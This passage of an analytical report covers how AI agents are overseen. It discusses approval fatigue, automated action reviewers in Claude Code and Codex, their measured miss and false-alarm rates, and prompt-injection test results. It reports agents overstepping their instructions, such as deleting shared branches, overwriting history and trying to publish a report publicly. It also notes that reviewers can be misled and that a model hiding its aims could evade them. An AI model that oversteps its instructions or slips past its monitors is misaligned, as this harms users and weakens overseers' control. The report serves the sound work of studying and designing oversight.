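Users who approve a plan also can't account for what the agent hasn't read yet. In the invoice example, the plan would have looked fine because the agent found the hidden instruction only later. Software therefore has to compare each action with the approved plan and ask the user again when the agent departs from it in a way that matters.

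Between these extremes, an agent can stop at a few points during the task for the user to check its work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places these checkpoints to minimise the total expected time, including the time to find and repair mistakes. In the paper's experiment, 39 of 48 participants preferred the checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time.

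A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Let c be the time one check takes, t the time the agent takes per step, p the small chance of a mistake at each step, and k the number of steps between checks. If the agent has to redo everything from the mistake onwards, it repeats (k + 1)/2 steps on average. The expected extra time per step is then roughly

c/k + pt(k + 1)/2.

This is smallest when k is about √(2c/pt). With 20-second checks, 10-second steps and a 10% chance of a mistake at each step, the best interval is about six steps. If the chance of a mistake falls to 1%, the best interval rises to 20 steps. Agents should therefore stop less often as they become more reliable, and current agents make fewer mistakes than those of 2025.

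The calculation only covers time, though, and assumes that the agent can redo its work. The agent also needs to ask the user before any action that is hard to reverse, such as emptying a bank account, even between checkpoints.

### What Claude Code's users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve permission prompts by reflex and review plans more carefully.

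Users have also removed many of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% had rules allowing any command and another 43% had rules allowing anything run through an interpreter such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The interpreter rules are almost as broad as those allowing any command, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

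This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after answering many approval prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity have named it a core weakness of approving actions one at a time. One of the practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

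People who approve 97% of an agent's requests may still be paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 should be refused. A perfect reviewer approves 970. Someone who refuses 3% at random also approves about 970, but catches only about one of the 30 bad requests. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were bad.

The comparison with plans has a similar problem, because a user who rejects a plan may just be asking for a change, such as "add a test" or "use the other library", and the agent then returns a better version. A single command to list the files in a folder leaves much less to improve. Plan review also doesn't always produce a 39% rejection rate. In another company's deployment that Felder and colleagues cite, engineers approved 82% of plans.

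In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Skimming is sometimes sensible, for example when the agent works inside a sandbox and can't do much damage. The Singapore report cites Anthropic data showing that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they have shifted some of their attention from approving actions to monitoring the agent as it works.

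Users who try to check an agent's work can still miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers agent-written code that sometimes contained a mistake the supplied tests didn't reveal. The programmers missed the mistake in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Judging finished code is harder than spotting an obviously dangerous command, but the study shows that users' confidence is a poor measure of what they catch.

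### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic measured this directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it called a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful.

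The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, which blocked 937, or 89%. The published counts give the following breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the reviewer and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. The testers added little protection against these particular commands. Another 110, about one in ten of the total, got past both, so the reviewer can't be relied on to stop every such command.

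Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The testers' drop is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and some of the drop could come from differences between testers who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't.

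The headline comparison calls for caution because Anthropic ran the study on its own product while preparing to make automated review the default, and it chose which commands counted as dangerous. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they couldn't lose their own files by wrongly approving a command. People might read commands more closely when their own work is at risk.

Anthropic also didn't publish how often the testers refused harmless commands. If that rate was 13.6%, the same as for dangerous commands, the testers weren't distinguishing between the two at all. If the rate was 3%, which is how often Claude Code's users refuse commands, the testers were noticing some of the danger.

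Other experiments measured both rates, and people did much better in them. Yan's participants who approved each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and refused 5.9% of the required ones. Across Hossain and colleagues' four prompts, people blocked 45% to 76% of harmful requests and refused 8% to 14% of harmless ones. But bad requests made up 7 of 18 in the first study and half in the second, so participants were often reminded to stay alert. Such requests are rare in ordinary work, so Anthropic's design is more realistic in that respect, and its 13.6% may be nearer to what happens late on a working day.

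Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and their choice may have depended on the work they were doing. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

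### Approving a message that says too much

People may not see the risk in a friendly, well-written email that mentions somebody's illness as easily as a programmer sees it in a dangerous command. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested whether people notice such disclosures in messages an agent has drafted for them.

Each of the 300 participants received one of six situations, such as replying to a friend who wants help with a job application. They wrote their own message, read the agent's draft, and said which they preferred or that both were good. The agent's draft always contained sensitive details, such as another candidate's traumatic experience in the job application example. The researchers pointed out the privacy issue only afterwards, and asked how harmful each disclosure would be.

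In their own messages, participants disclosed an average of 15.7% of the details they later rated as harmful. When shown the agent's draft as well, 48% of participants preferred it or liked both. In the messages they chose, average disclosure was 38.4% if only a clear preference for the agent's draft counts as accepting it, and 55.0% if "both are good" counts too. The higher figure is a reasonable estimate for an agent that sends its draft unless the user objects.

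Only 85 people (28.3%) rejected the agent's draft and gave privacy as a reason. Others rejected it because it didn't sound like them, which protected the information by accident. Another 64 accepted the draft, often because they found its extra detail useful, and recognised the harm once the researchers explained it. An agent that learns to imitate its user's tone would remove the accidental protection without fixing the privacy problem.

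The drafts came from models from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers deliberately picked ones that leaked. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often current agents disclose too much, but its finding about readers doesn't depend much on the model. Participants may even have done better than ordinary readers would, since writing their own version first probably made them think harder about the content.

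Later work suggests that how the agent asks matters. Yan's prompts named the disclosure as an action, and 22 of 34 people refused to let the agent read private messages. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study instead had to find the disclosure within well-written text. When an agent asks the user to approve an outgoing message, the prompt should probably list the personal facts in the message and who will receive them, next to the full text.

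Such help may give users false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display of an agent's steps. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, the display helped users find errors faster but also increased their false confidence. Similarly, users may trust an incomplete list of disclosed facts and stop reading the message itself.

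User approval is the weakest safeguard when the information is about other people. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study tended to rate disclosures about others as less harmful than disclosures about themselves, so a user may read the prompt properly and still approve a disclosure that the person concerned would hate.

### The argument for keeping a human role

By contrast, Wang and colleagues argue that the remedy for approval fatigue is better human participation. They accept that current approval is "broken" and turns users into "OK-button machines". As of April 2026, all 21 production systems they examined involved people in security in some way. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent ran, 16 let people set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules. By their count, none used a model to check actions against the user's intent.

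They give five reasons why people remain necessary. Requests are imprecise, so a model that checks actions against them has a poor standard to use. Some missing facts exist only in the user's head. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that checks it. A rule or approval directly expresses what the user wants, while a model has to infer it. Finally, independent companies have all ended up relying on people.

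The last reason is much weaker now. Within months, Anthropic had made automated review the default for many Claude Code users, and OpenAI's Codex also had an automatic review mode. The count of 21 was never strong evidence that approval works, since companies may include approval prompts because they are easy to build or shift responsibility to the user.

The argument about direct expression doesn't distinguish between writing an instruction and approving a request. A user who writes "never touch the tax folder" has thought about what they want, but one who clicks "allow" for the fiftieth time may have expressed very little. The point about attackers also applies to people. The Singapore report mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

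The argument about missing facts is much harder to rebut. Wang and colleagues point out that even as models improve, none can work out something the user has never told it. Anthropic's experiment doesn't test this argument, because its commands were obviously dangerous and nobody needed private knowledge to refuse them. The two findings are reasonably compatible. People are poor at catching a rare bad command in a long series, but some questions only they can answer. Developers should have agents ask for facts that only the user knows, and use sandboxes, fixed limits and automated review to guard against bad commands.

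Agents could prompt users less often. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that letting Claude Code run sandboxed actions automatically reduced its prompts to users by 84%.

### Sorting ten household actions

A household agent could apply the following rule before each action, stopping at the first line that fits:

1. Refuse if the action breaks a user rule, hands over a password or login code, or reveals what another person told the user in confidence.
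2. Do it if the user has already specified the action, including who and how much where these matter, or has given a standing allowance that clearly covers it.
3. Ask if the action is hard to undo, spends money, discloses personal information, commits or affects someone else, or depends on a fact only the user knows.
4. Otherwise do it and record it where the user can look.

Refusing here means that the agent doesn't act and explains why. The user can still do the thing personally.

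| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add the school's term dates to the user's own calendar | Do | Easy to undo and affects nobody else |
| Reorder dishwasher tablets for $12 | Do | The user allows repeat orders under $50 from this shop |
| Move a dentist's appointment to Thursday at 3, as the user asked | Do | The user has already decided |
| Buy a $400 washing machine after the user said "sort out the washing machine" | Ask | Costs money, and the user may have meant a repair |
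| Give a Marketplace buyer the home address and agree a pickup time | Ask | Discloses the address and commits the user to a visit |
| Send the reunion details to a stranger who claims to be a cousin | Ask | Only the user may know whether this is true |
| Permanently delete 2,000 old photos to free up storage | Ask | Nobody can get them back |
| Buy a coat in a sale | Refuse | The user has a rule against buying clothes |
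| Read a login code from a text message to a caller who says they are from the bank | Refuse | Hands over access to the account |
| Explain a missed dinner by telling a neighbour about the partner's diagnosis | Refuse | The partner shared it in confidence |

The last refusal is the most debatable because the partner may not mind. The agent can avoid the issue by writing only that the couple can't come, and the user can add more if the partner agrees.

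If the user keeps approving the same kind of request, the agent could propose a narrow rule, such as sending the address to buyers who have agreed on a price and a time. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, since they may come from fatigue, so the user should have to confirm the new rule separately. For reversible actions that still seem worth a quick check, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. A countdown would suit the dishwasher tablets if the shop accepts cancellations, but not the photos, because a user who is out of the room would lose them by doing nothing.

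## Using an automated reviewer in place of the user

With a countdown, the user doesn't have to click, but someone still has to watch the screen. An automated reviewer is a model that decides in the user's place, so most actions don't need someone watching. Anthropic and OpenAI both released one for their coding agents in spring 2026, and they now also check actions automatically in products for people who don't write software.

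### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as a middle option between having the user approve every file change and command and turning those checks off. Anthropic has also explained in some detail how it works.

Many actions never reach the reviewer. The software first applies the user's permission rules and allows a built-in list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because programmers normally keep a history of changes there and can inspect them later. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, requests to websites, calls to outside tools and file operations elsewhere on the computer.

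While auto mode is on, the software ignores user rules that are too broad. For example, a rule allowing any Python command would let some of the riskiest commands skip the reviewer. Narrow rules, such as one allowing a code formatter, still apply. Anthropic accepts that its list of overly broad rules will always be incomplete.

Because the built-in list treats reading as safe, the reviewer does little to limit what the agent learns from the files it can reach. It protects those files mainly when the agent tries to send something out, so users still need to set access limits beforehand.

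The reviewer model starts with a quick check of each action it receives. It answers only "block" or "allow", without reasoning, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it answers "allow", the action runs. If it answers "block", it receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Most actions pass the quick check, so the model only occasionally needs the careful reasoning, which is slower and uses more compute.

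Both checks use the same written criteria. More than twenty rules block actions such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside, turning off logging and changing systems that other people rely on. A few narrow exceptions allow actions such as installing software the project already lists. The reviewer then considers whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction.

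In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work in a project's history). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode should block that deletion because the request was vague, the deletion could not be undone, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

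### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. The software removes the agent's explanations and the results that its tools returned.

The reviewer does not see the agent's explanations because they might persuade it. For example, the agent might make a plausible but false claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. The reviewer does not see tool results either, because web pages, files and messages can contain prompt injections. If an injected instruction leads the agent to send stored passwords to an unfamiliar server, the reviewer can recognise, without reading the instruction, that the user never asked for this. This partly answers Wang and colleagues' worry that an attacker who misleads the agent may also mislead the model checking it.

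The agent still reads the planted line, so a separate scanner checks tool results first and adds a warning to anything that resembles an injection. An attack therefore has to influence the agent despite the scanner and produce an action that looks like something the user wanted.

Anthropic varied how much information it gave the reviewer. The reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach when its input included the explanations and tool results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it was given only the actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

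Without tool results, the reviewer can lack context it needs to judge an action. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. By August 2026, Anthropic had supplied some of the missing context in another way. Before the agent uploads code, the reviewer gets information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the reviewer gets the current state of the project's files.

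The destination matters, as contextual integrity would suggest, because code that is appropriate to send to a team's private store can be inappropriate to send to a public one. In one incident at Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so whatever it does seems authorised. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the instructions at the handover, while it can still compare them with the user's own words. The reviewer checks the second agent's actions again when the results come back, but at that point it only adds a warning.

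### What follows a refusal

When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. In the branch example, it could list the branches that seem old and ask which ones to delete. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent has no way to reach a user, the software ends the run instead.

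This arrangement limits the harm from a mistaken refusal, which usually leads to one retry instead of a stalled job. But it also gives a misdirected agent more than one attempt, and the reviewer could wrongly approve any of them.

### Codex Auto-review

Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent Codex, depends more on the sandbox. Codex works inside the sandbox without review, and Auto-review judges only requests to go outside it, such as connecting to the internet or editing a file in another folder. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised.

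Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---:|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review denied | 7 |
| Codex continued by a safer route after a denial | 4 |
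| Codex stopped and asked the user after a denial | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. The sandbox did much to keep the number of prompts low, because it made review unnecessary for about 93% of the actions.

The snapshot measures convenience but provides little evidence about safety, because it doesn't show whether the 713 approvals were right. OpenAI separately reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had already approved, but a reviewer that allowed everything would have scored 100% on that sample.

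OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes a reviewer that sees more than Claude Code's. It normally sees the user's messages, the agent's actions and visible updates, and the tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, as long as it changes nothing. The extra information helps with a case like "job abc123", because the reviewer may be able to see where the name came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to the text that Anthropic removes. In Anthropic's comparison, the reviewer did better when it saw less, but Anthropic tested only its own reviewer on its own test cases.

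Codex responds to refusals much as Claude Code does. It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or 10 within the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one denied action for a single retry. Auto-review also checks the retry, taking the user's approval into account, and can still refuse some kinds of action.

### Beyond programming

OpenAI lists "a separate check before dots act" alongside the Custom Rules that users write for their dots, and *Introducing dots* includes action review and approvals among the ways users stay in control. According to *Getting started with your dot*, the user chooses what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time. The check may resemble Auto-review, which OpenAI uses in its design for running agents that stay active over long periods.

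Auto mode has spread faster. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026, although people who had deliberately chosen another setting kept that setting. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would make the same change in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

Reviewing errands is probably harder than reviewing code. A coding agent works largely in files that can be restored, whereas an agent that handles mail and purchases acts mostly through outside accounts, where a sandbox can't contain the effects. The judgements are also less clear-cut. Sending a stored password to an unknown server is nearly always wrong, but whether to give a buyer the seller's home address depends on what the seller has agreed to. Anthropic used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode elsewhere, but its published safety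 figures cover only Claude Code and are weak evidence about mail or shopping.

A reviewer might not have kept Robb's address private either. Claude Code applies the user's permission rules before the reviewer checks an action, except for rules broad enough to allow almost any command. If Muse had worked the same way, Robb's "always allow" setting could have let the reply go out unreviewed. If the agent's offer below his minimum price had reached a reviewer, the reviewer would have had a better chance of stopping it.

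### Missed dangers and false alarms

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. A reviewer that blocked everything would have a false-negative rate of zero and a false-positive rate of 100%.

In March 2026, Anthropic published both rates for the quick check alone and for the two checks together. It measured them on 10,000 real actions from employees' work with Claude Code, 52 real actions that overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

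| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoned check removes most of the false alarms but also allows some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught. Anthropic understandably accepted that tradeoff, since a tool that wrongly blocked one action in twelve would frustrate users, and many would turn it off. OpenAI made a similar choice with a model that reviews code for errors. It accepted slightly more missed errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass safeguards that raise too many.

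The 17% miss rate is the most important of these figures because it comes from real overreach by an agent that was trying to help. It is also the least precise, since about nine misses in 52 cases is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that were flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a reviewer to spot.

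In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the agent might overwrite the shared history to do it, which the request didn't cover. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. An approval prompt would suit these cases well, since the user knows what they meant.

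How these error rates feel in practice depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose 10 of 10,000 reviewed actions are dangerous. With a false-negative rate of 17% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the expected results are about as follows:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocked | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Allowed | 2 | 9,950 | 9,952 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

About five of every six blocks are false alarms, even though the reviewer blocks only one in 250 harmless actions. Harmless actions are so much more common than dangerous ones that the few blocked by mistake outnumber the dangerous ones blocked. Half of the blocks would be correct only if about one action in 200 were dangerous.

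Stopping eight dangerous actions is still worth forty retries. But if users can override refusals and learn that most are mistaken, they may start overriding them by reflex, much as they approve prompts.

The same arithmetic makes counts of blocked actions hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a refusal and calls this evidence that auto mode works. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce that figure if each session had about 26 reviewed actions. The refusals may well have prevented harm, but someone would have to examine them to find out.

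Letting an agent retry after a refusal makes the reviewer somewhat more likely to miss a dangerous action. If an agent made three dangerous attempts and the reviewer had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through 43% of the time. The usual risk is lower because most agents try something safer after a refusal, and a reviewer tends to judge similar attempts alike. But the example shows why both companies limit the number of refusals.

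### Newer figures

OpenAI's test results from April look better than Anthropic's from March, but the two sets of cases are less comparable than they seem. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached, a false-negative rate of 9.7%. It denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets and uploads to outside servers. When they also counted destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%, although they considered many of the additional misses too minor to matter.

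Synthetic cases may be easier than real ones. In Anthropic's March tests, the reviewer missed 5.7% of the synthetic leaks and 17% of the real cases of overreach. These were different kinds of danger, so the gap can't be attributed to realism alone, but it is a reason not to conclude from OpenAI's 9.7% and Anthropic's 17% that OpenAI's reviewer is better.

By August, Anthropic had newer figures, including the 89% block rate from the study with paid testers. Others came from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that spent two weeks testing the reviewer with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

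Anthropic had already seen some of those attacks, which would make the result look better than it should, so Apollo held back a second set. On that set, the stronger reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on that set also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. The attacks were deliberately harsher than ordinary use, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate for real work.

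None of this shows that the 17% has fallen, because Anthropic published no new result for the original 52 cases. Obvious dangerous commands and deliberate attacks are different from a helpful agent going slightly too far. Anthropic also gave no new false-positive rate with the August figures, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from blocking more actions overall.

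### Comparing flagged sessions

Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions, among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had opted in to having their data used for training and analysis. The grading model rated how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, on separate scales from 0 to 10. On the severity scale, 0 meant a reversible change to a scratch file, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

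Harm counted as serious from a rating of 7. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Because users chose their own mode, the comparison could be biased in either direction. If they follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, the manual group will contain more sessions in which an agent could damage a live system, which will make manual approval look worse than it is. The bias could also favor manual approval, because auto mode lets agents work for longer and more can go wrong in a long session. Anthropic didn't publish enough detail to separate these effects.

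The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions, 6.3% would be 63 harmful sessions. If they flagged 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, 2.4% would be 72. Auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but the published figures can't rule it out.

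The comparison is still some evidence for auto mode, since it comes from real work and the gap is large. A much better test would assign consenting users to a mode at random and count incidents of serious harm across all their sessions.

### The test with 72 scenarios

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run prompt injection tests on Claude Code and Codex as they stood on July 17, 2026. The company used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

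| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The true success rate could be above zero even with no successes in 720 attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is at least 5% for any p up to about 3/n, which is roughly 0.4% for 720 attempts.

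But ten runs of the same scenario aren't ten independent trials, because a model that resists a particular attack once will probably resist it again. If only the scenarios are independent, n is 72 and the upper limit is about 4%. The correct limit probably lies between this and the limit that treats every run as independent. Even 4% would be a good result, though it matters a great deal to someone whose agent reads hundreds of messages from strangers.

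The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because the Claude models resisted almost all of the attacks even with permission checks off. That left the reviewer almost nothing to stop. The difference was more visible in Codex, where successful attacks dropped by about 70% with auto-review.

The ranking of the two companies deserves some caution because Anthropic paid for the test, and Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which left out safeguards built into the companies' browser tools. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. The attacks had been tuned against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and did not change during the test. An attacker who could keep adjusting them against the current system would probably do better.

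### The objection that reviewers are opaque and unpredictable

An automated reviewer lacks the deterministic enforcement that Michael and Roesner looked for in permission systems. It may allow an action in one session and block nearly the same action in another, and nobody can predict its decision by reading a rule. Testing cannot prove that it will always stop a particular kind of harm.

Users may also not understand when the reviewer acts. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user asked what triggers the reviews and how to disable them. The developers have partly addressed this problem. OpenAI publishes Auto-review's policy, and Claude Code can print its reviewer's default rules. But users can't tell from a policy how a model will apply it to an ambiguous request, and the policy doesn't help someone whose app approves actions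 automatically without notifying them.

The developers concede much of this. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review gives up determinism so that it can weigh intentions and circumstances that a fixed rule can't. Their testers found cases in which it was misled into approving actions it shouldn't have, and the developers don't expect reviewers of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees. They also say Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed.

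Proponents of automated review argue that the realistic alternative is inattentive approval or no approval step, not careful human review. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off. A reviewer that misses one dangerous action in six is a large improvement on such blanket approvals.

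The reply is convincing for people who had already stopped checking. It is weaker for those who still check carefully, and Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them. This matters more now that new sessions start in auto mode, which people previously had to choose. The reply also comes from programming, where an agent can produce hundreds of prompts in a day. Someone whose household agent asks five questions a week may well read all five, and replacing those questions with a reviewer would lose more than it gains.

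Developers can also leave the reviewer less to decide. OpenAI advises Codex users who see too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox first, by adding a specific folder or allowing a precise command, such as the one that runs a project's tests. Software then handles those cases the same way every time. As Anthropic points out, this takes some effort because each new capability needs configuring, but the model's unpredictable judgement is then needed only for actions that are hard to settle in advance.

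## Letting the user follow, stop and undo the agent's work

Users approve some actions they shouldn't, and automated reviewers miss others. The user then has to notice what the agent did, stop it and repair what they can. This matters more now that many agents ask for approval less often, because people increasingly learn about an action only after it has happened.

### Ways to see what an agent is doing

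A plan shown beforehand lets the user correct a misunderstanding early, but it can't show what the agent will actually do.

A live view shows the agent's screen or steps as it works. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes one in which the user and ChatGPT see the same page. Live views suit short tasks with a risky moment, such as filling in a payment form, but not an hour of research, because hardly anyone will watch it all.

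Notices take less attention. The software alerts the user when a chosen event occurs, such as a payment, a message to someone new or a failed step. Robb needed one when Muse accepted the buyer's offer. Too many notices bring back the problem of too many prompts, so ChatGPT's research tasks send alerts only when something changes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*. But a user who hears nothing about flight prices for a week can't tell whether prices held steady or the task stopped running, unless the software also logs each run.

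A record lists every action and, ideally, everything the agent read. Few people will read it daily, but they will need it after something goes wrong. If an agent followed a planted instruction, for example, the user will want to know which messages it had opened beforehand. A summary is much shorter, so people are more likely to read it.

### Why a summary is weaker evidence

The agent's model writes the summary from whatever text it still has. It may have lost the early steps of a long job, it can make mistakes, and, as with approval prompts, a misled agent may describe its actions wrongly. The surrounding software creates a record by adding a line for each tool call it handles. If an agent reports that it archived 2,000 messages but the record contains 1,960 moves and 40 deletions, the user should believe the record.

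A log entry such as "clicked at 412, 380" is accurate but useless to most people, and a list of opened files doesn't show why the agent opened them. A good design would probably link each sentence in a summary of the agent's work to the log entries behind it. The log should be kept where the agent can't write, because an agent that can edit its own log can also corrupt it.

Some products have recorded less than a customer might assume. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* covers a product that OpenAI has since replaced with ChatGPT Work. It says the compliance logs for business customers included conversations but not individual actions, such as requests to connected apps. An employer investigating a leak could have read what an employee asked for without seeing each step the agent took. For the newer agents that teams build and share, administrators can view activity and usage in a console,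 according to the May 2026 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes*.

### Taking over, and work in the background

When a task required a login, ChatGPT agent paused and its takeover feature let the user control the browser. The software captured no screenshots during that time, which kept the password from the model. When the user handed control back, the agent tried to continue from the same point. It was still signed in, as with 1Password's method. On certain sites, a "watch mode" also required the user to supervise the agent.

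Current products do more while nobody is watching. ChatGPT Work's browser runs on a separate computer and, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, continues after the user leaves the conversation or closes their own computer. It pauses when it needs a sign-in, a confirmation or other input. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that OpenAI's Dots review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations.

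Users can pause one of OpenAI's dots at any time, but finding out what it has been doing takes some effort. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, tried one in its launch week. The app had a Recent Activity list, but each user had a single dot with one long conversation that the app's search didn't cover, so users had to scroll back to find something from earlier in the day.

ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can start at a set time or in response to an event, such as an incoming message. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains how to edit, pause or delete them. Event-triggered tasks call for more caution than timed ones, because a stranger may be able to start the agent by sending a message.

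### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best data on how people supervise agents. It covers Claude Code use from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed, and measures it in turns. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
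|---|---:|---:|
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |

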